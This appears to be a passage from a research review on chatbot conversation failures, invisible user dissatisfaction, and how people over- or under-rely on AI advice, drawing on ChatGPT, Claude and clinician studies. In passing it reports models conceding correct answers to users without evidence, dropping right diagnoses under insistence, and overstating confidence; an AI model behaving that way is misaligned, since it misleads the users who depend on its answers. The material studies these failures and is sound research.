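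Training on human ratings may add to the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that it teaches models to be helpful and often penalizes evasive replies, so a provisional answer is a sensible strategy for the model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec add that standard training rewards the next reply more than the outcome of the conversation. For example, a confident paint estimate looks more helpful than a question about the ceiling, but it could lead the user to buy the wrong amount.

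These explanations are plausible, but none of the three studies tested them by changing the original training. In the closest experiment, Trinh and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3 32B, extra training with rewards for good questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found.

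The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other. This shows that rewards can change the habit, but it doesn't show that they created it.

Another approach is to teach models which questions are worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affected success on software tasks and used the results to design the training.

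### When to start again

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put everything they have said into a single message. Their tests on four kinds of task suggest that both steps help. GPT-4o scored 59.1 percent when the pieces of a request arrived one at a time. The score rose to 76.6 percent when the simulated user repeated all the pieces at the end of the same conversation, and to 90.9 percent when they came in one message with no earlier conversation.

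Repeating everything in the old conversation recovered only about half of the loss, because the earlier wrong answers were still there for the model to build on.

Users can ask the model to combine what they have told it into one new message. They should check this message before using it, because it may include the model's guesses as well as their own requirements. In the paint example, a careless summary would still include the ceiling in the area to be painted. A better request would be "How much paint do I need for one coat on 30 square metres of bedroom wall? I'm not painting the ceiling."

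A fresh start can also lose something useful. In one part of *Hy-MultiTurn*, leaving out the model's earlier replies reduced the errors it had introduced, but in another part, including them helped it keep track of less prominent requirements. The new message should include any paragraph the user has approved and any decision the user has made based on the model's suggestions.

Restarting makes sense when the model keeps returning to something the user has rejected, when its answer has accumulated details nobody asked for, or when late information has changed the whole task. A single slip usually needs only a correction, and there is less reason to restart a translation or another job whose parts are independent. Consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely for some of the document-search systems in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*. All these tests used simulated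 conversations, so they don't show how much time real users would save by restarting, or whether those users would realize they needed to.

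## Noticing that a conversation has gone wrong

Users can repair or restart a conversation only after they notice that something is wrong, and often nothing on the screen shows it. A program that crashes displays an error message, but a chatbot that has misunderstood a request usually replies as fluently as one that has understood it.

In their study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible when something went wrong but the user gave no sign of it. A failure is visible if the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request. Because the distinction depends only on what the user typed, a mistake that someone notices and fixes in a word processor without telling the chatbot counts as invisible, just like one they never notice.

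### Failures without a complaint

The AI model that labelled the conversations found failures in 63 percent of them. Of these, 79 percent had only invisible failures, 12 percent had only visible ones, and 9 percent had both. A company that monitored its chatbot by looking for complaints would therefore miss about four in five of the conversations the labeller counted as failures.

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into types. In the most common type, the walkaway, the user stops writing before the problem is solved. For example, someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets one that doesn't work and closes the chat.

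Silent mismatches are also very common. The chatbot answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and the reply is plausible enough that nobody objects. The paint estimate that included the ceiling is an example.

In a confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints a conversation that fits this description, although the paper classifies it under a different scheme. A user who had learned that *hiu* is Thai for "hungry" asked whether a similar phrase meant "thirsty for water". ChatGPT answered that *hiu* specifically means hungry and offered another phrase, and the conversation ended there. But Thai speakers do say *hiu nam*, literally "hungry for water", to mean thirsty, and ChatGPT's phrase means being short of water or dehydrated.

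Each of these three types was more common than visible failure. The rarer types mostly need a longer conversation to develop. In a drift, the replies lose their connection to the original goal. For example, a question about one phone's battery might turn into a general buying guide. A chatbot may also contradict an earlier answer, such as whether a traveller needs a visa, without acknowledging the change. In a partial recovery, the user gets one mistake fixed but not everything that depended on it. An itinerary might end up with the right flight but a hotel booking for the wrong night.

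In a death spiral, the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections. Another of the reprinted conversations comes close to this, with a user who was building a browser extension and kept getting the same error message. ChatGPT blamed the quotation marks, and the user objected that it wasn't the quotes and that they had been through this before. Two replies later, ChatGPT blamed quotation marks again, putting them first on a list of likely causes.

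How easily people notice a failure depends partly on the subject. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where people can tell something is wrong when the code doesn't run. Creative writing has no such test, and silent mismatches were unusually common there.

### What the labels can't settle

The walkaway is the type most open to doubt, because people also stop writing when they get a good answer. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the labeller had to judge from the reply alone whether the user left satisfied. Two AI labellers agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49 percent of the time when they read the raw transcripts, but 91 percent when they read the short reports of tags instead.

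People who send one message also have no chance to complain. In conversations with more than one turn, 50 percent of failures were invisible, rather than 79 percent.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports much better results from a larger edition of WildChat, the collection that Potts and Sudhof used. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the chatbot completed the user's main task. Even among occasional users, the completion rate was at least 70 percent for eight of nine kinds of request. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a chatbot can complete a task and still get a fact wrong. But a precise failure rate means little if people can't agree on whether a conversation succeeded, and two people who checked a sample of the completion labels agreed with each other in only 62 percent of cases. Their kappa was 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement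 and 1 means perfect agreement.

Counts of user reactions depend just as much on the definition. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8 percent of multi-turn WildChat conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used a broader definition of feedback and found it in the second message of 30 out of 34 conversations.

Asking users directly avoids some of the guesswork. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had college students submit ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, each with a purpose, a note on the outcome and a rating. The students rated the 194 usable conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but their notes and ratings indicated that 23.1 percent had failed in some way.

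One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT wrote was inaccurate. The transcript contained no sign of this problem. The 23.1 percent figure isn't a general failure rate because the students chose which conversations to submit. They could also report only the problems they had noticed. But the study shows that users can be well aware of some failures that an observer can't see.

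Software is poor at detecting this hidden dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that disappointed them, and tested whether a program could detect that disappointment from the user's next message. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, wrote "SHORTER". On a measure where random guessing scores 17.8 percent and perfect detection scores 100, the best method scored about 33 percent and GPT-5.1 about 26. When GPT-5.1 was also given the chatbot's preceding reply, it could mistake an ordinary change of subject for dissatisfaction.

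This result supports Potts and Sudhof's main point, since unhappy users often show little sign of it. But it also suggests that an AI labeller can't reliably tell a satisfied user from a dissatisfied one, which makes their percentages doubtful.

### Fewer failures with newer models

Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate was under 10 percent, down from 41.7 percent for the original replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

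That last result was almost inevitable, because no user was there to read the new replies and react to them. The lower failure rate is more informative, but Opus 4.6 also did the labelling. Potts and Sudhof argue that a strong model can reliably detect the mistakes of much weaker ones. That argument doesn't apply to a model that grades its own answers and those of its contemporaries, because it may make the same factual mistakes. The true failure rate could well be higher than 10 percent.

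The re-run also casts doubt on the original rate. Single-message conversations made up 63 percent of the full sample. If 41.7 percent of them failed, the failure rate among longer conversations would have to be

(62.6 − 0.63 × 41.7) / 0.37 = 98 percent

for the total to come out at 62.6 percent (the 63 percent reported above, before rounding). Even for GPT-3.5, that is hard to believe. The 2,000 messages may have been easier than the rest, or the labeller may have been stricter in one run than in the other.

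According to the tags behind the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never went off topic, whereas the original replies did in 3.7 percent of cases. It answered without asking for a clarification that the labellers thought necessary in 21.7 percent of cases, down from 39.5, and made an unstated assumption in 10.0 percent, down from 15.8. But it delivered more than the user had asked for in 27.9 percent of cases, up from 17.2, and users can more easily overlook a wrong guess in a longer reply.

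### Do skilled users fail more often?

AI fluency is skill in working with AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that fluent users had more failures than less fluent users did. They analysed 20,969 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation on a four-level scale. Refining a request over several messages raised the rating, and passively accepting a reply lowered it.

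Among the most fluent users, 64 percent of conversations contained a failure, compared with 24 percent among the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof attribute this partly to the difficulty of the work. On a five-point scale of complexity, the most fluent users' tasks averaged 3.1 and the least fluent users' averaged 1.5. The most fluent users also reacted to far more of their failures. The table below shows roughly how 100 conversations at each level would divide, based on the published percentages. The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

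| | Highest fluency | Lowest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 36 | 76 |
| Only visible failures | 38 | 3 |
| Both visible and invisible failures | 12 | 1 |
| Only invisible failures | 14 | 21 |

Potts and Sudhof stress that purely invisible failures make up a much smaller share of fluent users' failures. But in many conversations, fluent users caught one problem and let another pass. Counting those, they left a failure unremarked in about a quarter of their conversations, compared with about a fifth for the least fluent users. So fluent users reacted to many more problems, but the table gives no reason to think that they let fewer pass.

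Much of the paradox may also come from how the labels work. AI models assigned both the fluency rating and the failure label from the same transcript. Pushing back counts towards both, because it is evidence of skill and also makes a failure visible.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT two questions in one evening. The first answer is good, so the user ends the conversation, and the labeller sees one message and little sign of fluency. The second answer is bad, so the user corrects it three times, and the labeller rates their fluency as high. The user was equally skilled both times and got the higher rating only because the second answer was bad.

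Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model that accounted for the length of the conversation and the complexity of the task. Higher fluency was associated with both more success and more visible failures. This is some evidence that engaged users do better on comparable tasks, but AI models rated fluency, complexity and success from the same text, so the adjustment can't remove the overlap between those ratings. A better test would rate people's skill in one set of conversations and count their failures in another.

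Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. People who used it on more days completed more of their tasks. They behaved differently from occasional users from early on, and few people changed their habits much, which suggests lasting differences between users. However, frequent use isn't the same as skill, and whether a task was labeled complete depended partly on how concrete the request was.

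### Friction in conversations with Claude

The WildChat studies mostly describe old models on an unusual service. Shao and colleagues, at Stanford University, studied 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool and gave the researchers only grouped results, so they couldn't check any label against the original conversation.

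The researchers developed their labelling questions on conversations from WildChat, using ten for each question. At first, the AI labeller matched their answers 56 percent of the time. They revised the wording of the questions until the labeller matched every answer. This is a weak test, because they checked the questions on the same conversations they had used to revise them.

Most requests were imprecise. They averaged 2.74 on a scale from 1, for vague goals, to 6, for precise requirements with criteria for success, and the most common score was 2. In 41 percent of conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once, which received the lowest score for dividing up the work. People took more care with high-stakes tasks, such as contracts with legal liability. Those conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks, and the requests scored 21 percent higher for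 precision.

Friction is anything that slows or blocks the user's progress towards their goal. The labeller found friction in 49.7 percent of conversations and named its main source. The user alone was the source in 19.4 percent of the conversations with friction, nearly always because the request was underspecified. The model alone was the source in 38.6 percent, mostly because it couldn't do something (28.5 percent) or made something up (8.3 percent). In the remaining 42.0 percent, the causes compounded each other, typically when the user left something out and the model then misread the request.

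These shares depend on a judgment about who should have prevented the misunderstanding. In one of the reprinted WildChat conversations, a user asked for a comic video script about "the NK". ChatGPT wrote about North Korea, but the user meant the Night King, a character in *Game of Thrones*. One labeller might blame the user for the abbreviation, another might blame ChatGPT for not asking what it meant, and a third might blame both.

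Friction does not always mean a conversation has failed. The user explained the abbreviation in five words and got a new script. Shao and colleagues count this exchange as productive friction, which leads to clarification, better understanding or a better result. Unproductive friction ends in confusion, delay or no progress.

### Which responses went with a good outcome

In 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction, the user took an active step to deal with it. Users made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material, in 49.7 percent of cases, and reformulated the request in 22.3 percent. Only 0.8 percent started over, but this figure leaves out people who opened a new chat.

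The table shows how often the friction was productive after different responses. The first three rows are specific responses, and the last two are broad groups.

| User's response | Productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenging the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checking for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question | 67.1% |
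| All direct repairs | 61.8% |

Rewording did worse than challenging, ending unproductively in 19.8 percent of cases. Trying again after removing an image ended unproductively in 40.4 percent. The gap between rewording and challenging may be smaller than it first appears, because some outcomes were mixed and up to 18.5 percent of challenges could have ended unproductively.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a user who switches from rewording to challenging will succeed 81.5 percent of the time. People choose their response according to the problem. Suppose that misunderstandings end well 80 percent of the time and missing capabilities 40 percent, whatever the user does. If 90 percent of challenges concern misunderstandings but only 30 percent of rewordings do, the success rates are:

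Challenging: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent

Rewording: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 percent

Challenging looks 24 points better, although in this example the choice of response makes no difference at all.

Problems differ, and so do users. A user has to find a fault in a model's reasoning to challenge it, and that takes knowledge of the subject. People often reword a request because they can't tell what went wrong. A user who objects without that knowledge may do no better than one who rewords.

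The outcome label is also hard to assign, because an objection followed by a revised answer looks like progress even if the first answer was right. In the medical tests, simulated patients who merely insisted on a wrong diagnosis got some models to drop a correct one. The labeller can catch obvious cases, such as Shao and colleagues' example of unproductive friction, in which ChatGPT guessed which synthesizer a song used, the user suggested another, and ChatGPT conceded without any evidence. An unwarranted concession is much harder to recognize when it comes with a fluent explanation.

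There is still good reason to be specific, because "That total leaves out March" gives the model a fact it can use, while rewording the request may add nothing new. An experiment that randomly assigned users a way to respond could measure the benefit, but in this study users chose for themselves.

### Passive users and active ones

The two large studies seem to describe different kinds of people. Users reacted to a problem in only about a fifth of the failed ChatGPT conversations, but they actively dealt with the problem in nearly four-fifths of the Claude conversations with friction.

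The labels probably explain much of the difference. Potts and Sudhof's labeller looked for anything wrong with the answer, including errors that nobody mentioned, while Shao and colleagues' labeller looked for difficulty between the user and Claude. Its instructions did cover incorrect output, but a false answer is easy to overlook when the user accepts it and the conversation continues smoothly. Shao and colleagues' study therefore seems to measure mainly what people do about problems they have noticed.

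Length matters too. Most WildChat users sent one message and so couldn't have reacted, while even trivial tasks on Claude.ai averaged 6.5 turns.

People also used the services differently. Some of WildChat's traffic was hardly conversation. For the fluency study, Potts and Sudhof removed 4,335 conversations based on a widely shared recipe for writing image prompts and 1,654 that apparently came from an automated character in an online game. The prompts written with the image recipe often seem to have missed what the user specified. All the removed conversations date from before October 2024, so similar ones probably raised the failure rate in the earlier study.

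Inexperience is a less likely reason for WildChat users' silence. Hicke and Tomlinson compared what people used WildChat and Copilot for, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

The years and the models differ as well, and comparing the two studies can't separate those influences. People may have become more active since 2023, or Claude may give them more to respond to. But the findings are compatible even if neither is true, because people can act quickly on the trouble they notice and still miss a great deal. Neither study shows how much they miss.

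### Signs of trouble

Feeling good about a conversation is weak evidence that it went well, as shown by the students who were satisfied even though their tasks had failed. Having to repeat a request or correction is a better warning sign. In Ojewale and colleagues' study, 30.0 percent of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12.0 percent of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.1. Harder tasks need more messages, so length alone isn't a reason to worry. But if a second correction changes nothing, it makes sense to restart, because a third is unlikely to help.

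Details that the user never mentioned deserve attention because they may be guesses. If the model plans a trip around a rental car, the user can ask what else it assumed. Material nobody requested also deserves attention, and it became more common in the newer model's replies.

Another bad sign is an answer that changes when the user has supplied no new information. Either the first answer was wrong or the model changed it only because the user objected, and objecting again won't show which. Asking what evidence supports each answer is more useful than asking the model whether it is sure.

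Precise details such as page numbers, dates and sources can make a wrong answer look well researched. One student noticed that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text. Someone without the current edition would have had no reason to suspect this. Deciding how far to trust such an answer is a separate problem from noticing that something is wrong.

A silent mismatch gives no warning of this kind, because the reply is competent but answers the wrong question. Users can notice it only by comparing the result with their original goal, which is easy to forget after several turns. They can write that goal down in a sentence before they start and reread it before they close the chat. None of these studies tested this habit, but it takes less than a minute. Someone who has written "paint for the bedroom walls, one coat" has a good chance of noticing that the estimate includes the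 ceiling.

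## Judging the AI's answer and deciding whether to follow it

The user has to accept, change or reject the AI's answer. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers call avoiding both errors appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who suspects that a figure is wrong but uses it anyway has met only the first requirement.

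How often people follow the AI doesn't show how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts 80 of the answers might accept exactly the 80 right ones. But a user who picks 80 at random would accept about 16 wrong answers and reject about 16 right ones.

### Why one person makes both mistakes

If the random user becomes more suspicious and accepts only half the answers, they accept 10 wrong answers instead of 16 but reject 40 right ones instead of 16. More trust would have the opposite effect. People who can't tell good answers from bad will make both mistakes at almost any level of trust, so a general warning to be careful mostly reduces one mistake while increasing the other.

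Even experts sometimes reject correct AI advice or accept wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a tournament in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave its final answer. The teams missed a correct suggestion in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs agreed with it, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5 percent. People tend to credit advice that matches their own view, which can make them trust an AI that shares their mistake and reject one that doesn't.

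On other questions, an AI could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but they chose the best moment only 9 percent of the time. In 73 percent of cases they muted too late, after the AI might already have lost them points. In 18 percent they muted too early, by almost half a round on average, and missed the points it could still have won.

Distrusting an AI doesn't reliably stop people from following its bad advice either. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants used an assistant instructed to make false claims and received feedback that exposed its errors. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61 percent of the final trials.

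Having an answer available may be part of the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. They almost never declined when they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right without it. Rewards for accuracy made participants follow the AI less and overrule it more often.

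People can also wrongly reject an AI's advice when it is unwelcome. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people departed much further from the AI's judgment when it judged a statement deceptive than when it judged one truthful. They also departed further as the AI expressed more confidence. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because people who ignored the AI would give middling judgments, which are further from more extreme ones. But the difference between deceptive and truthful judgments suggests that reliance depends on what the AI concludes as well as how confident it sounds.

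### Length, tone and agreement

A user who can't check an answer directly has to rely on other cues. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested which cues 301 people relied on. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

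The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
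| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore held useful information that was missing from their explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. With easier questions, the same trust would have been less misplaced.

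In another experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the wording is accurate. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was.

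Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

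People can also be misled by agreement between an AI's conclusions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. They followed the advice more when the two conclusions matched, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the conclusions matched. Seeing the two conclusions conflict didn't change people's decisions.

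Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, apparently by making people follow the AI more in general. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it more can raise scores even if people have learned nothing about which answers to doubt, so a better average score is weak evidence of better judgment.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check the facts in sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people, but those who saw only the search results and quotations it had found did no worse. When the AI was right, people who saw only this evidence were right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for unaided people. Showing the evidence without a verdict lets people judge it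 for themselves instead of encouraging them to agree with the AI.

How people read the task and use the chatbot's replies also seems to matter. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's replies and measured the extent to which they ended up in people's finished work. The 77 participants worked on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who relied too heavily on the chatbot often skipped reading the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. Some accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. This is a correlation, and the careful readers may also have known more.

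### Can the model say when to doubt it?

If models have information about their own errors, showing it to users would help, but less than one might hope. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. But a model that reported 80 percent confidence for every answer could be perfectly calibrated and still give the user no idea which fifth of its answers were wrong.

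*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In one influential set of tests, the average AUC was 0.79. The paper also gives the example of a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and withholds its least confident answers. To cut its error rate to 5 percent, the model must also withhold more than half of its correct answers.

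Asking the chatbot how sure it is introduces another bias, because models tend to be more overconfident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested models on questions with four possible answers, only one of which could be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100 percent. The total ranged from about 198 to 315 percent, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from about 135 to 243 percent when they were presented as the user's. Pasting an answer into a new chat as someone else's suggestion may therefore produce an estimate that is less inflated but still too high.

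In Gor and colleagues' tournament, confidence scores were least useful when a team and its AI disagreed, which was when players most needed them. Choosing an answer by the AI's reported confidence in those cases worked barely better than chance. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that an AI was right, but players gave more weight to surface features such as quotations. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question did help teams drop wrong answers.

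### The pooled evidence

Two meta-analyses measure the combined effect of these mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues published an automated update in October 2026. Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so a g of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher than the other's. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

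| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted user against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Assisted user against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.53 puts the average assisted user ahead of about 70 percent of people working alone. But in both analyses, assisted users fell short of synergy on average. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't evidence of a decline, because the intervals overlap and the analyses cover different kinds of AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that the 2024 analysis mostly covers simple systems that predate today's language models, while the update covers only generative AI.

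Results differ greatly between studies, and 93 to 98 percent of the variation in each row of results reflects real differences rather than chance, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office or clinic. Excluding the eight outliers among 54 experiments shrinks the update's shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant.

Relative skill explains some of the differences. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combining them led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between options, and to a gain that wasn't statistically significant on tasks that involved creating something. In the update, AI help raised people's scores much more when the AI was the stronger of the two.

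In the update, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations were associated with larger gains over the person working alone. Participants recruited from online crowdwork platforms gained less than others. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that differ in one feature also usually differ in others.

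People may also need more practice than most experiments offer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they didn't. This is also a comparison across studies, but it makes sense, because people who never learn the outcome can't tell which explanations to trust.

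### When a person improves on the AI

Whether checking an AI's answers improves them depends on three numbers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the final answers is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

The first part counts right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts errors that the person fixes. The total is higher than p only if (1 − p)c is greater than ph, which means

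c/h > p/(1 − p)

When an AI's answers are 75 percent accurate, a person who reviews them improves accuracy only if they are more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. That ratio has to exceed 9 at 90 percent accuracy and 49 at 98 percent.

Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors and spoils only 5 percent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer fixes 40 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls to 89.5 percent, slightly worse than with no review. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who still corrected 40 percent of the errors would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 120 to improve accuracy.

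The condition explains why a better AI is harder to improve on even if the person's judgment stays the same. In practice, c may fall too, because a strong model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the same condition differently. They call it Human Correction, and it holds if the person is right in more than half of the cases where the person and the AI disagree and the final decision follows the person. They prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer on which both agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy. In the notation above, the condition is (1 − p)c > ph. They also prove a general version that allows for people who change their minds after agreeing with the AI.

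If the person is more accurate than the AI, the reverse condition, Algorithmic Correction, matters instead. It requires the AI to be right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the AI over the person's first judgment.

Campagner and colleagues applied their theory to seven sets of medical decisions. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Most of the AI systems were simulated. The values of c and h below are calculated from the published counts.

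| Task | AI alone | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (h) | c/h | Ratio needed | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 70.0% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66.4% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 83.5% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 77.9% |
| Knee scans | 80.2% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77.3% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 80.8% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80.3% |
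| Ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84.2% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88.2% |
| Colorectal lesions | 72.9% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80.2% |

The clinicians in the last row corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at almost the same rates as the invented reviewer above. They raised accuracy by seven points because their AI was right 73 percent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the same rates would have lowered accuracy.

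In all four tasks where the combination fell short, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But judging by their counts, the main problem in these tasks seems to have been underreliance, or rejecting correct advice. The radiologists reading knee scans kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right one for wrong advice only 21 times. In the other three tasks, underreliance was at least five times as common as overreliance. Asking the clinicians for a diagnosis first may have made them more attached to it, but the results are still a reason not to treat overreliance as the only danger.

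It can also help to have people decide only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 it was least confident about. The majority verdict of several unaided people was right on 71.3 percent of those 280. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, or to 91.3 percent when the people also saw the AI's evidence.

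These figures are slightly too favourable because the researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences. When more practised people repeated the task, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people working unaided.

### Trials with clinicians

Professionals should be better than the public at judging answers in their own field. The best-known test of this is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

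The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the scores can't establish whether they ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 beforehand, while the physicians wrote their own. The marking also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, a task in which fatigue and time limits don't affect a model.

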